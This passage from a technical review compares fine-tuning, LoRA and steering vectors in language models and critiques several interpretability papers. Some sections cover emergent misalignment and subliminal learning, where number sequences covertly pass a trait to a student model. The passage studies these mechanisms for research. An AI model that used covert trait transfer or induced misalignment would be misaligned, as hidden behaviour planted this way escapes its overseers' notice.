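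One explanation is that much of each vector has no effect on the answer. Suppose two vectors share a useful part of length 1, and each also has an irrelevant part of length r that is perpendicular to the useful part and to the other vector's irrelevant part. Their cosine is 1/(1 + r²), which is only 0.1 for r = 3. The vectors may also change the answer in different ways. Either way, a low cosine between fine-tuning and steering vectors would be weak evidence that the two families differ, unless vectors from repeated runs of one method have a much higher cosine with each other.

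### Vectors in place of reinforcement learning

The same question arises for a harder task, solving mathematics problems, in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and training favours the attempts that earn a reward. They trained all the weights, a rank-4 LoRA, or only one constant vector added at the end of each layer. The table gives accuracy in percent when the training and test problems came from the same collection, either GSM8K (school mathematics) or MATH (competition problems).

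| Problems | Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No training | 0.6 | 29.3 | 1.1 | 66.0 |
| GSM8K | All weights | 78.9 | 86.5 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| GSM8K | Vectors | 73.8 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| GSM8K | LoRA | 76.5 | 85.4 | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| MATH | No training | 1.5 | 28.7 | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| MATH | All weights | 44.5 | 70.4 | 27.4 | 52.4 |
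| MATH | Vectors | 51.4 | 65.3 | 22.1 | 50.8 |
| MATH | LoRA | 53.7 | 69.4 | 24.3 | 50.4 |

The vectors matched or beat full training in two of the eight cases. In the other six, they fell 1.6 to 6.6 points behind but still achieved 80% to 94% of full training's improvement. When trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, the vectors beat full training in three of the four models.

LoRA usually narrowed the remaining gap to full training but did not always close it. It was still 3.1 points behind for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, and more than two points behind on GSM8K in two models. Sinii and colleagues nevertheless write that LoRA always closes the gap, and attribute this to its finer control over what it adds to the residual stream.

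They also conclude that training only amplified reasoning skills the models already had, which depends on their working assumption that a vector can't create new features. Much of the improvement may have a simpler explanation. An attempt earned a reward only if it put the correct answer in a marked box, and a model that starts at 1% on school mathematics has probably not learned to do that. Teaching it the format could raise its score a great deal without changing its reasoning much. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors beat full training on MATH by seven points, which suggests that full training could have done better. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings.

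These scores show that a vector can imitate much of what fine-tuning does, but they don't measure whether the fully trained models' residual streams shifted along the vectors. Testing that would require comparing the shifts directly.

### Training both at the same time

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compared steering adapters with fine-tuning to first order. The researchers also trained a LoRA and a post-block adapter together in one model. The combination did little better than either alone, which they attribute to the two learning the same directions.

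At the start of training with a squared-error loss, the adapter is proportional to R Yᵀ and the weight update to R Fᵀ, where R holds the errors in the layer's output over the training examples, Y the unedited outputs, and F the neuron activations. Because R comes first in both products, both updates can initially write only directions that appear in the errors. The researchers acknowledge that the two updates could still give most weight to different directions, so they compared them. In three layers of a Llama model trained on Winogrande, the 50 strongest directions of the two updates matched almost one to one. On 100 prompts in Llama-3.2-1B, the shifts produced by the LoRA and the adapter also had high cosine similarity.

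The researchers then forced the two apart. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions that the LoRA can write, they replaced the adapter's output matrix W_2 with

(I − VVᵀ) W_2,

which removes those directions from the adapter. The cosines fell to almost zero, while W_2 remained substantial in size.

Constrained joint training was more accurate than unconstrained joint training in seven of nine combinations of model and task, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. It made no difference in one and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points in the other. It beat the best single method in three combinations, by at most 0.6 points, matched it in two and did worse in four. On Winogrande with Llama-3.2-1B, it scored five points below a rank-16 LoRA, which had slightly more trainable parameters.

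The researchers describe weight updates and steering as complementary, and suggest that one might handle knowledge retrieval and the other procedural logic. The experiments give little support for this division. The two learned the same thing unless the constraint forced them to differ. A simpler explanation for the modest gains is that two updates of limited rank waste capacity if they write the same directions. The earlier mathematical result, that the combination can represent functions that neither can alone, shows only that the two could play different roles.

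The agreement also has a narrow scope, because both updates were trained at the same time to minimise the same loss on the same examples. A concept vector is usually computed from an average difference in activations, without minimising a loss.

### Does fine-tuning find an independently extracted vector?

Some steering vectors can't be used to answer this question because they agree with fine-tuning by construction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds its vectors by averaging the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompts, so each vector is the average fine-tuning shift. Such a vector can be used to test whether a constant vector is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but an independent comparison needs a vector that could have been calculated before the fine-tuning.

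The most direct one comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. In subliminal learning, a model instructed to love cats, for example, writes sequences of numbers, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on those numbers also comes to prefer cats. The researchers calculated two vectors:

- The teacher vector is the average change in the original model's stream when the system prompt says to love cats instead of something neutral.
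- The student vector is the average change in the stream caused by fine-tuning on the numbers, with a neutral system prompt in both models.

The student was a rank-8 LoRA. As it trained, the cosine between the two vectors, averaged over layers, rose steadily. The cosine stayed near 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers written under a neutral prompt. Both vectors are computed by subtracting the same unedited activations, which could make them look alike, but this can't explain the rise because the control's vectors are computed the same way.

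Adding the student vector to the original model made it favour the trait. Resetting the student's residual stream along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait. Across 16 animals, students generally learned those that steering with the teacher vector could induce, and never learned the four that steering never induced. Still, Blank and colleagues caution that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

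This is good evidence that fine-tuning can learn a vector that steering uses, but the training data made that unusually likely. The original model wrote the numbers under the same prompt that defines the teacher vector, so imitating the numbers meant imitating that shift. When the researchers replaced the prompt with a steering vector, students learned the vector even if it was random and had no clear meaning. Text written by people would not be generated with such a vector. To test for the same effect with anger, one could average the residual-stream shift in Han and colleagues' fine-tuned model and take its cosine with their steering vectors for anger and for happiness.

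How closely fine-tuning agrees with steering also depends heavily on the training method, even when the data is the same. Full fine-tuning learned steering vectors more weakly and less consistently than LoRA did, and it didn't pass on animal preferences at all in the three models tested. LoRA training with plain gradient descent didn't pass them on either, although it reached a similarly low loss.

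### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model already represents the concept, and that training either a LoRA or a vector finds that representation. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. It extracted persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, at many points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B and found that even early ones could steer the finished model. So the directions already exist before fine-tuning, though that doesn't mean fine-tuning uses them.

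Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this question on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one area also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf studied three such LoRAs for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They shifted the residual stream in similar directions, scoring 0.90 on an index of agreement, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. This similarity doesn't show that steering shifts the stream the same way, and fine-tuned models could shift the stream in similar directions while using different components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three fine-tuned versions of a smaller Qwen model and found that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were the same in all of them.

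To get directions independent of fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the original model on the same responses twice, with a system prompt describing a reckless speaker in one run and a cautious speaker in the other. The differences between the two runs gave a small "persona subspace". Removing it from the stream throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

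This test is closer to ordinary fine-tuning than subliminal learning is, because the persona subspace did not generate the training data. But the removal also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the trained area, so it may have blocked the model from representing a reckless speaker at all. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that had already been fine-tuned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. These tests, by one author on one model, show that the subspace affects the behaviour, but they don't measure what share of the fine-tuning shift lies inside it.

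### Adding the vector during training

If fine-tuning normally learns a particular direction, supplying that direction during training should leave less for the weights to learn. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*. Before training, they ran the model on the reference answers and on its own answers, and took the average difference between the two sets of middle-layer activations as a vector. They added this vector on answer tokens while training a LoRA, then removed it for testing.

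In Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, ordinary training produced a shift in the middle layer that had a clearly positive cosine with the steering vector. When the vector was already present during training, the cosine was about −0.05. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 62.9%. The researchers suggest that the vector supplied mainly style and format, which left the weights to learn what makes an answer correct, but they haven't tested this directly.

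Fine-tuning should make up the difference between what the training texts call for and what steering supplies. Suppose the texts call for 2 units of anger and the model has none. If steering adds 2 units during training, the weights have nothing to learn along that direction. If steering subtracts 1 unit, the weights have to learn 3, and the model's output is too angry once steering is switched off. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that fits the second case. Steering a model away from a harmful persona during fine-tuning raised its rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%, but each condition was run only once.

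The vector was a poor substitute for training, despite the positive cosine in ordinary training. When Chen and colleagues added it to the normally trained model at test time, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.1% to 44.4%, and accuracy also fell in all five other combinations of model and data they tried. Adding it to the untrained model didn't help either. A fine-tuning shift can therefore point partly along a vector even when most of the shift's benefit comes from something else.

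## Which heads and neurons can write a steering direction from the weights?

Some of a model's own heads and neurons already write along the same direction as a steering vector. A researcher who finds them can change their output weights instead of adding the vector from outside. These heads and neurons are the fourth of the five meanings of "the same components".

### How Steer2Edit turns a vector into weight edits

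*Steer2Edit* begins with ordinary mean-difference vectors, one for the attention output and one for the feed-forward output of each layer. It then edits single components. Let W be the weights with which a component writes to the stream, meaning a head's share of W_O or a neuron's column of W_down. The method adds the rank-one update

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ,

where v̂ is the steering vector v scaled to length 1, k̂ is the input pattern that triggers the edit, and λ is its strength. All three come from formulas, without any training.

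The output direction must be v̂ because any other choice would also push the stream in directions other than v. The input direction k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. A component that receives the input z already writes an amount proportional to vᵀWz along v, and this k̂ makes the edit scale with that amount.

The strength depends on a cosine. If μ is the component's mean input, Wμ is its mean output, and the score is

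g = cos(v, Wμ).

The method chooses the strengths to maximise the sum of gλ over all components, minus a penalty on the absolute values of λ and another on their squares. The solution is

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

Here ρ sets the size of the whole penalty and α sets how much of it falls on absolute values. A component whose cosine lies between −ρα and ρα gets no edit. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 and the denominator is also 0.2. Three heads with cosines of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 then get these strengths:

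- (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 1.5
- −(0.3 − 0.2) / 0.2 = −0.5
- 0, because 0.1 is below the threshold.

The paper describes a negative λ as suppressing a component that opposes the concept. But on the component's mean input, the edit adds a positive amount of v whether λ is positive or negative. If the component writes against v, k̂ᵀμ is negative, so multiplying it by a negative λ gives a positive number.

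All the heads in a layer share one v, so their edits add up to a single rank-one update of W_O. The same is true of the neurons and W_down. On any token, the layer adds v̂ multiplied by a strength that depends on the activations, as a rank-one LoRA would. Choosing one head over another changes only when the layer adds v̂ and how much it adds.

For a single neuron, the mean activation affects only the sign of g, so the size of the score is the cosine between v and the neuron's column of W_down. In the toy model with v = (0, 1), the three columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have cosines of 0, 1 and 0.71. With the same ρ and α, column 2 becomes (0, 5) and column 3 becomes (1, 3.5). Together, these edits add about (0, 2.9) on both tokens. *Steer2Edit* gives neuron 2 the largest edit although it is barely active, whereas the attribution score used in neuron editing ranked neuron 3 first.

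### Which components Steer2Edit edited

The researchers tested three behaviours. For safety, v was the difference between refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, so it may also reflect how harmful the request was. For truthfulness, they compared answers that another language model judged true with answers it judged false. For shorter reasoning, they compared the shortest 5% of the model's solutions to school mathematics problems with the longest 5%.

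The paper shows the edits as heat maps without giving a count. The table's last column gives the average improvement across the two models over the strongest of three steering methods, when both methods did equally well on unrelated tasks.

| Behaviour | Models | Edited heads | Edited neurons | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct | A few, mostly in later layers | Almost none | 17.2% |
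| Truthfulness | Gemma-2-2B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | A few | None in Gemma, a minor part in Llama | 9.8% |
| Shorter reasoning | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | None in Qwen, a minor part in OpenMath | Many, across many layers | 12.2% |

The edits did as well as steering on unrelated tasks, but they could still lower accuracy there. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they raised the refusal rate under two kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 49.9% to 88.2%, but lowered average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common sense from 35.5% to 28.0%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they raised the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer from 40.3% to 53.1%, but lowered accuracy on other tasks from 65.8% to 62.7%. When a different model judged which answers were true, the share rose slightly less, to 50.6%, but accuracy on other tasks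 did not fall.

The researchers conclude that a few heads control safety and truthfulness, while many neurons control the length of reasoning. When they edited only heads or only neurons at different strengths, editing heads improved safety and truthfulness more, and editing neurons shortened reasoning more.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this pattern. No model appears in more than one row of the table, and both models in the last row were built for reasoning, so the difference may come from the models rather than the behaviours. The minimum cosine for selecting a head or neuron also varied. In the final search for Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was between 0.11 and 0.22 for heads and between 0.25 and 0.50 for neurons, depending on the setting. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it was only 0.03 to 0.16 for neurons. These thresholds worked best on validation data, so they are partly a finding, but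 they also make neuron edits rare in Llama-2-7B-Chat and common in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In addition, thousands of neurons but only a few dozen heads per layer jointly produce v, so a single neuron will usually have a lower cosine with v than a single head will.

Another result in the paper suggests that neurons can control refusal too. The researchers tried AUSteer, which scales selected activations while the model runs. Scaling 100 feed-forward units in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the refusal rate from 49.9% to 77.2%, with 30.2% accuracy on the other tasks. *Steer2Edit* reached a higher refusal rate, with slightly lower accuracy on those tasks.

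The paper also tests its formula by changing parts of it and scoring each version as the average score for the target behaviour multiplied by the average score on other tasks. The full method scored 0.427. Editing all components instead of a few lowered the score to 0.076, and replacing the cosine with a plain dot product lowered it to 0.039. The researchers take this as evidence that sparse edits and cosines are essential. However, editing all components or dropping the normalisation can also make the total edit much larger, which might be enough to break the model. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, editing all components did slightly better than the full method on both truthfulness and other tasks, so a concept edit doesn't always have to be sparse.

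### Removing a direction from the components that write it

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, use a steering direction to weaken a behaviour. They added irrelevant information to mathematics problems and collected up to 20 problems per model that the model solved in the original form but not in the altered one. From these they extracted two directions at every layer:

- The token-level direction compares the residual stream under the two prompts while the model reads the same written solution. It uses the positions where the extra information most changes the prediction of the next token.
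- The sequence-level direction compares the average stream over two solutions that the model wrote separately, one for each version of the problem.

To find the components responsible, Fu and colleagues measure how much each one writes along a direction d. For a neuron, this is n_j (w_j · d), averaged over tokens. Wang and colleagues used the same rule to find emotion neurons. Unlike the score in *Steer2Edit*, this measure grows with the neuron's activation. Fu and colleagues then remove d from each selected component's output weights by replacing W with W − ddᵀW. If d is (0, 1) in the toy model, neuron 3 ranks first, and editing it alone changes its column from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The output on the first token changes from (3, 1.1) to (3, 0.1).

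The final version removes the token-level direction from the top quarter of the neurons that write along it, and the sequence-level direction from every head that writes along it on average. In Qwen3-4B, it edits 824 heads, about 70% of the model's heads, whereas *Steer2Edit* changed only a handful for safety.

Averaged over five reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 65.5% on the altered problems and from 65.2% to 67.2% on the original ones. Fu and colleagues also applied the *Steer2Edit* formula to their sequence-level direction. On altered problems, this scored 4.7 points lower than their own method in the largest model (32 billion parameters) and 5.1 points lower in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The comparison somewhat favours their method, which used two directions instead of one.

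Another language model compared solutions to the altered problems before and after each edit. After the token-level edit, it found less misuse of the irrelevant information in 51.6% of cases and more in 4.4%. After the sequence-level edit, it found less in 26.4% and more in 20.2%. On the original problems, the sequence-level edit improved the efficiency of the reasoning more than the token-level edit did. But one edit changed neurons and the other changed heads, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the direction from that of the component.

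The tests for choosing the settings do separate them, and the type of component turns out to matter little. On 85 pairs of problems, average accuracy over both versions was 77.3% without an edit. It rose to the following levels:

| Direction removed | From neurons | From heads |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 84.5% | 82.4% |
| Sequence-level | 84.0% | 82.7% |

Removing each direction from either type of component therefore gave a similar benefit. The number of components had no simple effect on accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, removing the sequence-level direction from the top 41 heads gave 91% accuracy on the tuning problems, while removing it from all 824 gave 86%. With only 100 problems in each version, some of this variation is noise. These comparisons also lack a control that removes the same direction from randomly chosen heads, so they don't show how much the ranking contributes.

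### Which trained weights produce the direction?

A component can help produce a steering direction without writing along it. An early neuron might write something else that a later head turns into the direction, and a method that uses only output weights would miss the neuron. *Weight Patching* can find such components because it measures how a change anywhere earlier in the model affects the direction.

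The method needs two models with the same architecture, such as a base Llama model and the version trained to follow instructions. The researchers first obtain a steering vector for an instruction, such as writing only in capital letters, by comparing the trained model's residual stream with and without the instruction. They check that adding the vector to the base model makes it follow the instruction more often. Then they copy one component's weights from the trained model into the base model, keep the prompt the same, and measure how far the stream moves towards the vector:

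effect = (similarity after the swap − similarity in the base model) / (similarity in the trained model − similarity in the base model).

An effect of 1 would mean that swapping in this component's new weights closes the whole gap between the two models. The swap covers a neuron's weights in W_gate, W_up and W_down, or a head's weights in W_Q and W_O.

Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for a model with three billion parameters and 20 days for one with 13 billion. The researchers therefore also use an estimate, the change in each weight times the gradient of the similarity, which takes less than half a minute. The estimate's top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the exact method's top 1,000 in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one.

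They compared the results with a form of activation patching that copies a component's activation instead of its weights from the trained model. For the instruction about capital letters, activation patching ranked heads in the middle layers highest, while weight patching ranked neurons in the early layers highest.

The two methods can both be right despite this disagreement. Suppose that training changes an early neuron so that it detects the instruction, and that a later head with unchanged weights copies the neuron's output to where the model needs it. Activation patching gives the head a high score because the head's activation carries the signal. Copying the head's weights does nothing because they are the same in both models, but copying the neuron's weights gives the neuron a high score because training changed them.

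The researchers' further tests fit this explanation. Disabling a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced how well the model followed the instruction, but copying those heads' trained weights into the base model restored little of that ability. The early neurons that weight patching ranked highest did well on both tests. The second test favours these neurons, since the researchers had selected them for how well their weights restored the direction. But the test measured whether the text followed the instruction, so the result was not guaranteed.

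The two rankings agree better when heads are traced back to neurons. For each of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, the researchers looked for the neurons whose weight changes would most help to supply its input. These neurons overlapped with the top weight-patching neurons by 34 to 37% on average, depending on the model, and by 54 to 57% for the best-matching head. The researchers treat this as structural support for their account. However, some of the agreement comes from the scoring method. The tracing score and the estimate used to rank neurons both multiply by the same weight changes, so a neuron that training changed a lot can rank high on both, whatever its role.

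The six instructions shared few of their top source neurons, and restoring the top 2,000 for one instruction usually helped that instruction most. The researchers picked these six instructions because their steering vectors worked well, so the findings may not extend to behaviour that no single direction controls.

### Does a successful edit show where a concept is?

Results like these may not show that safety is located in a few heads, or that following instructions is located in early neurons. The most influential objection to this kind of inference came from work on facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined ROME's reliance on activation patching and found that the patching results did not indicate which feed-forward layer would be best to edit. Editing could change a fact even at a layer where patching gave no sign that the model stored it.

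The paper points out that researchers often validate a location by editing it and checking that the model's behaviour changes as expected, and it cites Dai and colleagues' work on knowledge neurons as an example. This check doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence for the location is stronger, whether changing that component is necessary, or whether another component would have been a better choice.

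*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extends the objection from facts to a concept, truthfulness, and from layers to heads. The researchers used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly. They trained a classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and chose the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. They steered at those heads by adding the average difference between their outputs for true and false answers.

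In initial tests, steering at the selected heads scored much better than steering at 16 sets of 16 random heads on a measure that combines how true and how informative the answers are (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering at random heads often made no noticeable difference.

But the vectors came from the same activations as the selection, so heads with poor classifiers may simply have had poor vectors. To give every head a fair chance, the researchers trained the best edit they could find for each set. They used a rank-one LoRA on W_O, trained on pairs of true and false answers, and allowed it to write only through the chosen heads:

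Δh = (a · o) Σ W_h b_h, summed over the chosen heads.

Here o is the output of all the layer's heads before W_O is applied, W_h is the part of W_O that belongs to head h, and training adjusts a and b_h. With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as a LoRA that could write through every head, but in many cases the random heads did too.

A set of 16 heads might give training too much freedom, so the researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective as the LoRA on all heads, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. If the same proportion held across the model, about 200 heads would work equally well, though a sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error. The heads the classifiers selected kept only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers, not what the model writes.

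*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* concludes that a successful edit cannot, by itself, show that a concept is located where the edit was made. The experiment supports this, although the single-head edits were not fully confined to one head. Each edit writes to only one head, but its strength on each token depends on a · o, which is computed from every head in the layer. The choice of head still matters for editing, since 19 of the 24 heads did not do as well.

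The geometry of a head helps explain the result. Each head in Alpaca-7B can write to a subspace of up to 128 dimensions in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. For a fixed target direction, the closest vector in a random subspace of that size has a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with the target. A trained edit can compensate for this poor match by using a larger vector, provided the part that doesn't lie along the target direction does little harm. It can also find a different direction that works. Training can therefore make many heads write something useful, including heads that have little to do with truthfulness in the unedited model.

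The objection applies to *Steer2Edit*, whose update lets a component write v̂ exactly even if its original weights could only approximate it. The method's success shows that the chosen heads are good places to add v, but not that other heads would be worse after equally careful tuning. The test that edits only heads or only neurons has the same weakness, because it uses one formula for both instead of finding the best edit for each. To support its claim to have uncovered "genuine, setting-dependent circuit structure", the paper would need to compare its edits with optimised edits at components that the formula rejected.

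Fu and colleagues' edit only removes something that the selected components already write, so its effect is harder to attribute to a new ability. But removing the direction from neurons and removing it from heads worked about equally well, so neither type of component can be its only source. *Weight Patching* swaps in weights that training produced instead of searching for an optimal edit, so it is better evidence about where one trained model differs from its base model. A second round of training on different data might lead other neurons to write the same direction.

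## Which later components carry an edit to the output?

After an edit changes the residual stream by Δh, the later layers turn that change into different output words. Two edits that write in different directions may rely on the same later attention heads and feed-forward layers. Sharing these later parts is the fifth meaning of "the same components". Researchers test for it by tracing each edit's effect through the rest of the model and comparing which heads and layers carry it.

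### How patching finds a circuit

The researcher runs the model twice on the same text, once with the edit and once without. Everything before the edited layer is identical, so any later difference comes from the edit. The researcher then copies activations from the edited run into the unedited run, one connection at a time, and measures how much the output changes. A connection links the output of one head or feed-forward network to the input of a later one, so each copy gives the later component the edited version of one signal and leaves its other inputs unedited.

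Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, applied this to steering vectors for refusal. Most circuit studies look at a single next word, but steering changes a whole response. The researchers therefore gave the model the text of a steered response and treated each position as a separate test. If y is the token that the steered model ranks first at that position, and y* is the one that the unsteered model ranks first, the measure is

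m = logit(y) − logit(y*),

where a logit is the model's score for a token. They skipped positions where the two models agreed, and also ran the test in reverse on unsteered responses.

Patching every connection separately would take too long, so they used an estimate:

effect ≈ (steered output − unsteered output) · (average gradient of m).

The outputs come from the earlier component. The gradient is taken at the later component's input and averaged over ten steps as the steering strength rises to its full value. The attribution score for neurons uses the same idea. If steering changes a head's output by (0, 2) and the average gradient is (0.1, 0.5), the connection adds about 1 to m.

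A search then gathers high-scoring connections into a circuit, C. To test the circuit, the researchers steered the model but held every connection outside C at its unsteered value, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with C only − m unsteered) / (m steered − m unsteered).

Suppose m is −4 without steering, 6 with it, and 4.5 when only the circuit carries the change. The circuit then produces 8.5 of the 10-point increase, so its faithfulness is 0.85, the level Cheng and colleagues required.

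### Different vectors, similar circuits

For an ordinary mean-difference vector, the circuit needed 900 of the 8,790 connections after the steered layer in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B, and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen3 8B, which is between 8% and 11%. The remaining connections had almost no effect by themselves. The circuits still contain far too many connections for anyone to describe one by one.

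In Gemma and Llama, the researchers also trained two other vectors at the same layer. One training objective raised the probability of responses that express the concept, and the other favoured those responses over contrasting ones. The three vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. Their circuits were much more alike. Cheng and colleagues defined overlap as

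overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in the smaller circuit,

and found values of about 90% or more when they compared a smaller circuit with a larger one.

Dividing by the size of the smaller circuit makes this figure look stronger than it is. The smallest and largest circuits compared in Gemma had about 300 and 1,200 connections. If the larger circuit contains 270 of the smaller one's 300 connections, the overlap is 90%, even though those 270 are less than a quarter of the larger circuit. The result is still well above chance, since a random set of 1,200 connections would contain about 14% of the smaller circuit. For circuits of equal size, the researchers describe the overlap as high.

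Swapping the circuits is a better test of whether they do the same job. In this test, only the smallest faithful circuit for one vector carries the effect of another. The swapped circuit recovered most of the effect in every combination, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

This control shows that not just any large set of connections would do. It doesn't show that the circuit is specific to refusal, because some connections may matter for almost any strong edit at that layer, and a random set would miss most of those too. A circuit for an unrelated concept would be a better control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives a reason to use one. In its tests on a Qwen model, other structured directions of the same length as the intended steering vector could also steer the model, while random directions worked less well. In a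 Llama model, the effect depended more on the particular direction.

The three refusal vectors were also not fully independent. Some of the responses Cheng and colleagues used to train the other two came from a model steered with the mean-difference vector, so training partly rewarded imitation of that vector. All three vectors also act on the residual stream, at one layer and on one concept, so their agreement is not direct evidence about weight edits.

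The low cosine similarities are easier to reconcile with the shared circuit if later components respond to only part of each vector. In Gemma, the researchers used gradients to choose which entries of a vector to keep, set the other 85% or so to zero, and retained most of the effect. The remaining entries overlapped between vectors more often than expected by chance. This fits the earlier suggestion that much of such a vector is irrelevant to the behaviour.

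The agreement was incomplete. The researchers multiplied each vector by a head's value and output matrices, then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an internal vector to show which words it makes more likely. For one head in Gemma, all three vectors produced words related to "forbidden". For some later heads, only the mean-difference and preference-trained vectors produced related words.

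### Why steering barely depends on where heads look

Cheng and colleagues next tested which part of attention carries the effect. To freeze where the heads attend, they saved the attention shares from an unsteered run for each new token, then used those shares in a steered run to choose that token. Other tests froze what the heads copy, or removed the steering vector from the input to one kind of component. The table shows the loss of steering performance, averaged over three models and two sets of prompts.

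| Change to the steered run | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Freeze where heads look (QK) | 8.83% |
| Freeze what heads copy (OV) | 64.00% |
| Remove the vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.00% |
| Remove the vector's direct effect on feed-forward networks | 45.17% |

Freezing the heads' attention patterns caused a loss of 3% to 15% in all six cases. Consistent with this, almost none of the highest-scoring connections led to a query or a key.

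Some of this result follows from adding the same vector at every token. If the stream at each position s becomes h_s + kv, a head adds

Σ A_ts W_O W_V (h_s + kv) = Σ A_ts W_O W_V h_s + k W_O W_V v,

because the shares A_ts add up to 1. Layer normalisation changes the size of these terms but not the direction of the last one. Suppose a head takes 70% from one token and 30% from another. If its attention shifts to 20% and 80%, it still copies the same total amount of the steering vector.

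The vector also has limited influence on which tokens the head attends to. Adding the same vector to every key would raise all the match scores for a given query equally, and an equal rise cancels when the scores are converted to shares. The cancellation isn't exact in these models, because the keys also encode position and normalisation varies between tokens. The vector can also change the query.

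None of this applies to an edit that acts on only one token. If Δh is present only at the first token in the example, the head copies 70% of its usual amount before the shift in attention and 20% after it. Fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders also produce a different Δh at each token, so freezing attention might harm them more than it harms a constant vector. Any such difference would come from how Δh varies between tokens, and it wouldn't necessarily distinguish weight-based methods from residual-stream ones.

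### Steering near the end of the model

When a vector acts in the last layers, few later components can carry it to the output, so its route is easier to check by hand. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vectors, one layer at a time, that improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A vector added after the last layer can only change the scores for the next token. In Qwen, this closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. The vector mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the vector helped less and favoured "Step" as the opening word. Adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector when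 the model always chose its most probable token, perhaps because the vector kept acting on later tokens where it wasn't useful.

One layer earlier, the vector has an attention module and a feed-forward network still ahead of it. Sinii and colleagues inserted it at different points to see which one it needed:

- In Qwen, inserting it after attention kept more than half of the gain, so the feed-forward network and the direct path to the output did most of the work. Adding the vector to the value input of one particular head recovered the rest, while adding it to any single query or key did little.
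- In Llama, inserting it after attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the remainder.
- In both models, a new vector trained at the point after attention did as well as the original.

Attention patterns again seem to matter little for a constant vector. But Sinii and colleagues conclude that vectors trained at different layers can improve the same skill through different learned mechanisms. In Qwen, vectors trained at every layer except the last produced similar average shifts at the end of the model, with cosines of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's shift had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. Even among the earlier layers, the shift that a vector produced was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at the layers it passed through. The shared circuits that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore depend on steering at the same layer.

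### How an edited fact reaches the answer

The best evidence about how weight edits affect later components comes from edits to facts. In a prompt such as "Marie Curie discovered", most of the change that ROME or MEMIT makes appears at the last token of the name, but the model predicts the answer at the last token of the prompt. Only attention moves information between tokens, so at least one later attention layer must carry the edit from the name to the end of the prompt. That leaves open which layers do this and what the feed-forward networks contribute.

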